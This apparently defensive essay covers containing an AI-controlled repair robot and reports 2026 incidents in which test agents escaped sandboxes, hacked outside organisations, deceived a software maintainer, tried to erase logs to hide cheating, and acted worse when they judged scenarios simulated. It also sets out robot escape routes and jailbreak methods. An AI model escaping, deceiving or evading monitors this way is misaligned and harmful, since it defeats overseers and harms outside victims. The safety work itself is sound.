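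The best safeguard for a risky request is a second person who didn't hear the conversation. The first person writes down the robot's request and the reason given for it, and the second decides later from the note alone. This gives people the pause and outside opinion that gatekeepers in the AI-box game didn't have. The extra step slows the work, and someone running a shop alone would have to phone a colleague or refuse the request. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes another language model as the third party in a conversation. That would be quicker, but the same argument or hidden instruction might work on both models.

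### The bench robot at the counter

The bench robot keeps its sight and hearing because it needs to read labels and hear customers describe faults. Staff enter each job on a keypad, and the label-reading program passes on only part numbers, ratings and standard warnings. The microphone stays off until a staff member holds down a button, which keeps out most background voices but requires someone to be present for each conversation.

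Devices on the bench can receive text and speech from outside. A phone under repair may display a stranger's text message in front of the camera. Staff should put phones in flight mode, or in a shielded box if the screen doesn't work. A repaired radio plays whatever is on the air. The robot can test it with a known tone from a small signal generator, and a staff member can check the reception away from the bench.

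The robot can use standard sentences for prices, times and common faults, and can speak freely for up to a minute when a customer asks for an explanation. A filter checks these explanations for requests. Any request that gets past the filter goes to two members of staff, who follow the written procedure.

The shop should also prepare its customers to refuse and report certain requests from the robot. A sign on the counter could read: "This robot will never ask you to connect, send, buy or look up anything. If it does, please tell us." The sign would cost almost nothing, and it would give customers a reason to refuse before the robot tries to persuade them.

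## Leaving arms and hands

With a camera and two arms, the bench robot can read a screen, type, tap and plug in cables, which is enough to operate almost any computer within reach. It can do this without asking a person, who might refuse a strange request. The harness returns an error if the model tries to open a web browser through it, but if someone has left a laptop open on the bench, the model can use the browser there with the same movement commands it uses to hold a screwdriver. The software restrictions therefore work only while people keep the workspace clear of computers.

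Typing, like speech, is too slow for copying out the model file. At one key per second, typing 100 gigabytes would take nearly 4,000 years. But the robot could type a 60-word request to an AI agent on the internet in about six minutes, and that agent could then work at network speed.

The robot's own sockets are a bigger risk than any keyboard, because it might get a fast network connection by plugging a customer's phone into its update port. The port is behind a locked cover, but the robot's job is to open cases, and it has screwdrivers. The builder should put the port where the arms can't reach it and choose a lock that the robot's tools can't defeat.

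### How well AI systems control bodies

Google DeepMind announced its newest movement model in November 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

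The trial took place on working lines in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site ifeng notes in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how the robot would do over a full shift.

Robots have more trouble with finer work. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's results for its previous model, released in July. A robot with multi-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but it screwed in a bulb in only 36% and handled a ziplock bag successfully in 40%. Google DeepMind reports that version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. The tests covered more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift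 boxes and transferring liquid with a pipette.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent, depending on how they are connected to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found that the models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller or had simple tools for orientation. Without such a controller, none of the models got a simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

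An arm is closer to the bench robot's case. In one set of tests, the models controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When the models had to choose each movement of the gripper themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then gave them a cursor they could place on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised the success rate of the strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 6% to 32%.

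Pairing a language model with a ready-made movement model helped far more. On familiar tasks, the pair did worse than the movement model alone, because the language model sometimes overrode good suggestions. But on three new tasks that the movement model couldn't do, some of the language models succeeded in a few attempts. The simulator paused while the models generated their responses. That delay would be a serious problem for a real robot that has to keep its balance, but it matters much less for an arm bolted to a bench.

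Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model alone will understate what it can do inside a robot. The Decoder reports a similar result from a study in which language models wrote control code for seven manipulation tasks. The models failed without building blocks designed by people, but automated debugging and a growing library of reusable functions made up for the lack of them. The red team should therefore test the assembled bench robot, and repeat the tests after any update that improves the gripper control, even if the language model stays the same.

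### Relying on clumsiness

A robot that fumbles light bulbs may be too unreliable for repair work, which has to succeed nearly every time, but still able to escape using a phone, because it only has to succeed once. If a robot can insert a plug in 36% of attempts, and failed attempts do no damage and don't affect later ones, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Tapping a phone's screen is easier than inserting a plug.

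Robots may also soon stop being clumsy. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* set 15 household challenges that he expected to last for years, but robots completed 11 of them within months. One was inserting a key, which he had thought would require a sense of force, but a robot did it by vision alone after training on video demonstrations. A robot with that skill could probably also plug in a cable.

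In the meantime, clumsy robots can cause harm by accident. In one of Berman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real robot dog and judged that a small trash can was safely off to the left. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

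### Talking a robot into harm

People have talked some robots into doing hazardous things. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which AI-controlled robots refused direct orders to hurt someone but complied when the request was presented as dialogue for a film. A commercial robot dog even picked out crowds as places to put an explosive device. The attackers used only text and didn't tamper with the hardware.

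Barez gives no success rates, but the earlier *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) does. It reports attacks on a self-driving model, a wheeled robot that used GPT-4o for planning and a Unitree Go2 robot dog. An automated method of rewording harmful requests often had a 100% success rate. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) adds that simple prompts have led commercial robots to disclose confidential information, which would matter in a shop full of customers' phones.

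Newer models are harder to trick. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to jailbreak it in a robotics setting, compared with 82% for its earlier reasoning model for robots. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as routine ones. ifeng treats the 99.5% as a score on that test, but EconoTimes points out that Google DeepMind didn't identify it as one. A different model moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz, and it has no published figure.

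A resistance of 99.5% is reassuring for a single customer but less so for someone who keeps trying. If each new wording had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who tried 100 wordings would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

Refusals learned from text may not carry over to movement because the same movement can be safe or harmful depending on the situation. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks. But as Barez points out, a robot pours boiling water with the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Similarly, soldering a wire across a heater's safety switch is a reasonable way to test the switch, but leaving the wire there could start a fire.

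Splitting a robot's work between a language model and a movement model makes this harder. The language model may break a job into steps that each look harmless, such as "move the left gripper 20 centimetres forward". The movement model then turns each step into numbers for the motors, and may never have been trained to refuse. Neither model necessarily checks whether someone's hand is in the way. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tests part of the missing skill by asking models about common-sense dangers, such as handing hot coffee to a child.

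Researchers disagree somewhat about what to fix first. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises a paper, co-written by Barez, that recommends explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages and training data about physical danger. The paper's lead author, Alexander Robey, argues that robots in predictable places were often safe enough if they shut down at preset limits, but that AI-controlled robots need more layers of protection. In his own article, Barez puts more weight on safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that the arms can't enter.

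Barez's emphasis is better for containment because rules and training, like refusals, don't help if the model has a bad aim. But physical limits that allow a good repair can also allow a dangerous one, so the shop needs a person to check the finished work.

### Physical limits

Limiting the arms' reach does the most to keep the robot off the network. An 80-centimetre arm holding a 25-centimetre screwdriver can press a button 105 centimetres away, so the builder should keep phones, keyboards, card terminals and wall sockets well outside that distance. Steel stops in the joints, which software cannot override, limit how far the arms can turn. A clear plastic screen around the bench keeps the robot from pushing or throwing things beyond its reach.

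Operators should remove spare Wi-Fi adapters and any terminals the robot doesn't need from the area. Locking a terminal isn't enough, because the robot could still type on its keyboard. The robot's stop button and the computer that enforces its limits also have to be out of its reach.

Speed and force limits protect people. A moving arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms carries 2 joules at one metre per second but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. At the lower speed, each movement takes four times as long. A low force limit doesn't make a soldering iron safe, because a tip at 350°C burns at the lightest touch. For hot or sharp tools, the builder needs to keep people and arms apart.

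One safeguard is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arms when a person's hand breaks one of them. Safety engineers commonly assume that a hand can move at two metres per second. If the arms take 0.3 seconds to stop, the hand can travel 60 centimetres in that time, so the curtain has to be farther than that from the nearest place where the arms could hurt someone.

An interlock is a switch that cuts power to the motors when, for example, someone opens the screen around the bench. It should be wired directly into the motor supply so that no message from the model can override it. An emergency stop works the same way, but a person triggers it by pressing a button. The arms need brakes that engage when the power is cut, or they will fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

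Emergency stops are much better at preventing injuries than at keeping the robot off the network. Anyone can see that an arm swinging toward a face is dangerous, but an arm tapping a phone looks like ordinary repair work. By the time someone becomes suspicious, the robot may already have sent a message.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers many of these controls. It has one part for manufacturers and another for whoever installs the robot. The 2025 revision, which replaced the 2011 edition, defines the requirements for safety functions more precisely, adds cybersecurity requirements and absorbs earlier guidance on robots that work close to people. That guidance included limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and 65 newtons for the face.

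The standard is a good basis for the bench robot's arms, but it deals mainly with injury. A robot could meet every force limit and still type a password into a phone. The standard is also meant for workplaces, where people get training, while a repair counter has customers and sometimes their children. Perlo and colleagues argue more generally that existing rules for robots don't suit highly autonomous machines or ones that keep learning, because autonomy and continued learning make test results less dependable.

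Government advice on AI in industrial control reaches a similar conclusion about where to put the safety function. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which US, Australian and other agencies published in December 2025, advises against letting language models make safety decisions for industrial equipment. It also recommends human oversight and a safe way for the equipment to keep running or stop when the AI fails. European law will soon add a practical reason to use plain switches. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require AI-based safety functions to be approved by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, from 20 January 2027.

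### Anthropic's hardware standard

The Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic has released as a research preview, gives AI agents a common way to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Each device gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions the device accepts. The user can add facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then produces a reference file listing what the agent can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply.

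Early users have had good results. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent built a controller that restored a laser's exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors came from foam in the samples, not software bugs.

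The bench robot could use this kind of driver for its meters and power supply, since the simple commands would fit its list of fixed functions. However, the standard also lets agents control devices through a command line or code files, and lets devices and agents find each other across networks. Those features help a laboratory run several machines together overnight, but they would undo much of the robot's containment.

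The builder must also check what enforces the limits in the reference file. If the driver enforces them and the agent can edit the driver, the agent can remove them. The separate controller should enforce any speed limit, and the file should only describe it to the model. Anthropic is still developing safety evaluations with its partners and plans to publish its findings when it makes the standard open source.

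### Repairing a phone or a router

The shop can keep phones away from the robot until a customer brings one in for repair. A working phone has a screen the robot can read, buttons it can press and at least two radios. Flight mode stops messages arriving if the robot can only look at the phone, but a robot that can touch the phone can turn flight mode off with a tap. Taking out the SIM card blocks mobile data but leaves Wi-Fi. The shop has three better options.

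The first is shielding. A closed metal box or a room lined with metal mesh weakens radio signals. Engineers measure the effect in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten. Suppose a phone near the shop's Wi-Fi router receives a signal 50 decibels stronger than it needs. A box that removes 40 decibels would leave the phone connected. One that removes 80 would make the signal 30 decibels too weak, but a slightly open door or an unfiltered cable could use up most of that margin.

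Shielding lets the robot measure a running device, which is often the only way to find a fault. But a shield may only delay a message. The robot could write an email on an unlocked phone inside the shielded box, and the phone would send it when the customer got home. It could also change a router's settings so that outsiders could get in once the customer reconnected it. The robot therefore shouldn't touch the controls of a running device, even inside a shield.

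The second option is to remove the power before the robot starts. A phone without a battery can't transmit or store a message, but the robot can still replace its screen or resolder its charging socket. A router is easier, since staff can usually keep its power adapter. Staff can also remove the radios from some laptops, where the Wi-Fi card unplugs, but in most phones the radios are soldered to the main board.

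Batteries are often glued in, and a damaged one can catch fire, so a technician should open the phone and disconnect the battery. The technician should then take the battery away, because a robot that can solder can also reconnect it. The bench power supply is easier to overlook. The robot uses it to test radios but could also use it to start a phone, so the separate controller should lock the supply when staff enter a phone or router on the keypad.

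The third option is to leave the power-on test to a person. After the robot finishes, a technician reconnects the battery at another table and checks that everything works. This prevents the robot from operating a running phone, but it is slow when the first repair fails and the phone has to go back and forth. The technician must also decide which tests to run, since the robot could suggest joining a network or opening a web page.

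The best procedure for most phones combines the second and third options. Suppose a technician needs ten minutes to open a phone and disconnect its battery, and another five to test it afterwards. If the whole repair used to take 40 minutes, the robot saves the technician 25. The robot saves less time than it does on a radio, which it can handle from start to finish, but this procedure doesn't require a shielded room.

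Some faults appear only when the power is on. For those, the technician can attach probes to the board, put it in a shielded box with a mesh window and switch it on. The arms stay locked while the robot watches and reads the measurements. If the robot needs a probe moved, the technician turns off the power and moves it. If this would take too long, a human technician should do the whole repair.

### Hands without a network or a network without hands

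A builder who could grant only hands or network access would have to compare how lasting the harm from each could be and how far it could spread. Hands can injure someone permanently, whereas a company can often restore deleted files from a backup. But harm from the arms stays near the bench, while harm through a network can reach many other machines. Even if a manufacturer sold 10,000 bench robots with the same fault, the robots couldn't coordinate or spread the fault to other machines by themselves.

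An AI system with network access can also gain the use of hands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot and any device connected to the internet, though slow responses and poor reliability still limit them. A networked system can also pay or persuade people to do physical work. A system that has hands but no network access can get online only if there is a working connection within reach, and the shop has some control over that.

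The disadvantage is that the shop's staff have to check the bench before every job, and one forgotten phone is enough to undo the air gap. A network-only system doesn't depend on what people leave in the room, although its firewall rules need maintenance too.

When the main concern is a capable model with bad aims, hands without network access are safer than network access without hands, provided the arms are weak and the workspace is clear. But a robot that lifts hospital patients could kill someone with a single mistake, and it works in a room full of networked equipment. In that setting, a system that can only read records and advise the nurses may be safer, even with a narrow network connection.

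## Checking that the restrictions hold

Even a well-designed restriction can lapse. One forgotten phone can break the bench robot's air gap, and since the robot would go on repairing radios as usual, nobody would have a reason to check.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that AI agents had acted on real outside systems during security tests. The incidents help show how restrictions fail and how long a failure can go unnoticed. They are a poor guide to how often an ordinary system would misbehave, because the agents were doing hacking exercises without the usual cyber safeguards.

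### Three failures in one summer

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through the software package server, which they were allowed to use. OpenAI had several chances to catch this before the break-in at Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July.

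The agents were online again on 8 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert that started its response. Staff connected the activity with the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The delay was partly because information was split among different people. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

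Anthropic's models were told in their prompts that they were offline, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left the internet open, and the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and the partner, Irregular. OpenAI had a similar problem with the same partner. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found a case in which OpenAI's models had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website.

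Anthropic looked for incidents in its own tests only because OpenAI had disclosed one on 21 July. On 23 July it stopped all its cyber tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. A random 5% sample would have had about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of the six.

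The July review also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing records for an outside investigation in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but the search came months too late to stop any of them.

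AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and to measure what a capable attacker could do. Agents went beyond the task in 10 runs: 9 of the 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but warns that in several cases the outcome depended narrowly on people's vigilance.

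The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

| Tester | Restriction | What gave way | How it came to light | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access | A permitted service led to the internet | An alert about activity inside OpenAI | 11 days after the agents got back online, 54 after the first sighting |
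| Anthropic | No internet access, according to the prompt | A partner's configuration left the internet open | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the April case, seven for the January case |
| AISI | Internet allowed, but agents expected to keep to the task | Agents went beyond the task | An alert about outgoing data | About three days |

None of these cases was discovered by a monitor built to watch the test. AISI was quickest because someone was watching the traffic, and its staff stopped everything before they fully understood what had happened.

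### Anthropic's October decision

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four other ways in which models overstepped. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents.

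*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. It could have written more rules for the fetching tool instead, but Claude had already found a way around the existing ones. However, tests without live websites are a less realistic measure of how a model will behave on them.

Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI staff must now justify each decision to grant it, much as the bench robot's builder must justify each channel.

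### Before a run

The easiest way to check that a sandbox has no network access is to try to connect from inside it, because the settings may not have the effect someone intended. Before every run, a short program inside the sandbox can try several outside addresses, and every attempt should fail. The tester should also run the program on a machine that is online, where it should succeed. Otherwise, the tester could mistake a broken program's failure to connect for evidence that the sandbox is sealed.

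Such a check should have caught the open connections in Anthropic's four incidents. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. When two organisations share a test, one should be responsible for the check and the other should repeat it. Configuration mistakes are common even within one company. Anthropic reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found various errors that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

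OpenAI's sandbox could have passed this check, because direct connections were blocked as intended. Someone has to attack the sandbox to find indirect routes. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model do this before a series of runs. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely. The sandbox has no internet access and is ideally inside another sandbox.

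The test runs inside an outer sandbox because it can cause the failure it is meant to detect. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox, and the model reached the internet and published details of what it had done. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email.

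A barrier may be weak even if the first few attempts to get past it fail. A standard rule of thumb is that, when every attempt fails, the highest plausible success rate is three divided by the number of attempts. After 300 failures, the true rate could be as high as 1%, which would allow 100 escapes in 10,000 runs. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the rule assumes independent attempts and one model may keep trying the same few ideas. At OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, but agents got through on 8 July.

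The tester should then confirm that the task can be done inside the barrier, because an agent that can't finish its work there has a reason to look outside. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried to reach the internet through the package server. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. A person can catch this kind of mistake by trying the task in the same sandbox with the same tools.

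An agent also needs a way to give up. In the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. But neither measure is enough alone. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task, yet other agents went beyond it even with the instructions they needed.

The last step before a run is to write the boundaries into the prompt as instructions rather than statements of fact. The statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the firewall. A model that then reaches a website can conclude that the prompt is wrong or that the website is fake. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that the website was fake. It also took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as evidence that the setting was staged.

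The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies however the machine is connected, so a model that finds itself online has a clear reason to stop. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Clear instructions therefore help with some models more than others, but they take little effort to write.

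### During a run

A monitor can watch what a model writes in its reasoning, what it does with its tools, and what crosses the network. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its first three incidents. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written so often that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor accepted the claim. Network traffic is the hardest of the three for a model to explain away, because a meter that counts outgoing data doesn't process the model's explanations.

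OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of model reasoning, and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight and covers only one incident. Monitoring reasoning is still useful because it can reveal a plan before any data moves, but it shouldn't be the only kind of monitoring.

Traffic is easiest to monitor on a machine that should have none, since any outgoing data is a warning sign. AISI had a harder job because its agents were allowed online, and ordinary downloads looked much like the start of harmful activity. Decoys can help with this problem. OpenAI is adding tripwires, such as a false password that no legitimate job would need, so that an agent that touches one can be caught.

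The monitor's records should be somewhere the model can't write. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader wouldn't notice they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, but such an attempt might succeed if the only log were in the sandbox.

An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had correctly identified the test causing the trouble, but it continued. Under the company's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

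This makes stopping the default when people are unsure. That is the right default for a test, because a delay can let an agent into someone else's systems, which is worse than losing some computing time and a few results to an unnecessary stop. The procedure also has to name who may approve a restart, because otherwise the person under the most pressure to finish the work is likely to decide.

### After a change

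OpenAI's repair of the package server closed the known holes, but it didn't show that the new arrangement was secure. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can together create a gap, even if none of them looks relevant to security. It is therefore building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, without waiting for someone to decide that a change is important.

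A new model counts as a change too, even if the wiring and settings stay the same. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The builder should repeat the attack on the barrier with each new model, because it may easily find a hole that the old one couldn't.

### A hundredfold reduction

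After its incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during a hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with OpenAI's production software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each job) than with the simpler prompts the company uses for research tests. OpenAI also tried a feature that has another model review risky tool calls before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the incident's runs that OpenAI tested.

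A hundredfold reduction is very large for something that takes so little effort, and a builder who can get it should. But it works by changing what the model chooses to do, so unlike a barrier, it doesn't limit what happens if the model chooses badly. It is also the best result from preliminary experiments, and other models and tasks may not match it. The builder of the bench robot would probably start with a downloadable model and have to write and test a system prompt from scratch.

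A made-up example shows how a good prompt and a barrier work together. Suppose a model tries to escape in 5% of runs, and one attempt in 1,000 gets through the barrier. Over 141,000 runs, about the number in Anthropic's first review, the model would make 7,050 attempts and escape about seven times. If a prompt cut attempts a hundredfold but there were no barrier, the model would still make about 70 attempts, and any of them could do harm. With both, the expected number of escapes falls to 0.07, so there would probably be none.

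Multiplying the chance that a model ignores the prompt by the chance that it finds a hole in the restrictions gives the risk of both only if the two failures are unrelated, but the few models that ignore the prompt may also search hardest for a hole. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. Anthropic also says that Claude should behave well when other layers of defence fail.

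### When the model suspects a test

Some checks are less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested. An attempt to connect to an outside address works or fails either way. But an exercise in which the model tries to escape depends on the model making a real effort, and it might hold back so that people trust the barrier. If staff leave a decoy phone on the bench, the result is informative only if the robot would treat a customer's phone the same way.

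For more than a year, Anthropic has had to allow for models suspecting that they are being tested. In October 2025, it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of knowing that the scenarios were tests. Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent what the model would do in real situations, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. With Claude Opus 4.6, Upstox reports, Anthropic found that suspicion had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour and generally made it more compliant. The company still thought it could detect important problems, partly by studying the model's internal workings and partly by watching it in pilot use.

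A model's suspicion that it is being tested can weaken a result. Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. Its highest plausible rate of misbehaviour is then three divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. If the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in 900 of those runs, excluding them leaves only 100, and the highest plausible rate rises to three divided by 100, or 3%. The real uncertainty may be greater, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

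As a follow-up to its own incidents, Anthropic tested models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Nobody can tell from this test alone whether they would do the same on the real internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

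Bad behaviour should be treated as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replicated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers.

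Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, which shows that the model can choose to misbehave. A model may behave well only because it has noticed the test. The best supplement to testing is to monitor the system during its ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model's most concerning behaviours appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after an initial 24-hour review. Because monitoring produces evidence only after the system has started work, the barrier has to be in place first.

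### A checklist for the bench robot

The repair shop can adapt these checks with ordinary equipment. Staff can use a handheld scanner to detect Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile signals near the robot, instead of watching a network cable. Customers' phones would set the scanner off all day, so it works best before opening, with staff phones in another room and the shop's own Wi-Fi switched off. During the day, a separate camera can record the bench to a disk that the robot can't reach.

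Before the shop opens:

1. Clear the bench. Check that there is no phone, keyboard, card terminal or live network socket within reach of the arms when they hold their longest tool.
2. Compare the robot's case, seals and cables with a photograph from the last full inspection. If anything is different, leave the robot off.
3. Run the scanner beside the robot for five minutes while the arms and both models are working. Then turn on a phone to make sure that the scanner detects it.
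4. Ask the harness for a tool that doesn't exist, and send the separate controller a movement that exceeds the speed limit. Both should refuse. Press the emergency stop and check that the arms hold still.

For each job:

5. Have a technician confirm that the robot can do the repair with the parts, manuals and functions it has. Give the robot a standard way to say that it can't, and don't count that as a failure.
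6. Include the boundaries in the robot's instructions: "Do not operate phones, keyboards or network equipment. If you find a working connection, stop and tell a member of staff."
7. Let anyone in the shop press the stop button, including customers. Name one person and a deputy who may approve a restart, and require both to agree if nobody has found the cause.

Every week:

8. Watch a random hour of the bench recording, along with every moment when the arms came near a screen or a socket.
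9. Read all the week's odd events together, including those that seemed harmless, and send anything unexplained to the manufacturer. A strange request on Monday and an unexpected movement on Thursday may have the same cause.

After any update, repair, new tool or change to the room:

10. Repeat the first four checks, and have someone other than the installer do them.
11. With the shop closed and two technicians present, tell the robot to look for a way online and to stop if it finds one. Give it a decoy phone with no SIM card, connected only to a router that leads nowhere. If the robot gets the phone onto that router, keep it out of service until someone has closed the route and repeated the test.

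## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

The bench robot's checks take staff time every day, and its lack of network access leaves some repairs undone. The builder needs to measure the lost time and repairs to know which restrictions are worth keeping, and to have an answer when someone proposes removing one.

### Measuring the cost

The basic method is a paired comparison, in which the builder gives the same model the same tasks with and without a channel and compares how many it completes, how long they take and how much human work they need. For the bench robot, a technician could put known faults into 100 devices and let the robot repair them using its library of manuals. The technician would then clear the robot's memory, put the same faults back and repeat the test without the library. The builder needs to count human work separately, because the robot might complete as many repairs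 without the library only by getting more help from staff.

Suppose 8 devices get repaired only with the library and 2 only without it, so the repair rate is 6 percentage points higher with the library. Even if the library made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

A model's results also vary from one run to the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave seven models 45 hard software repair tasks, then ran them again with nothing changed. At the median, 13% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. They estimate that a comparison using 45 tasks detects a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while one using 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. A builder should therefore use as many tasks as possible and run each setting more than once.

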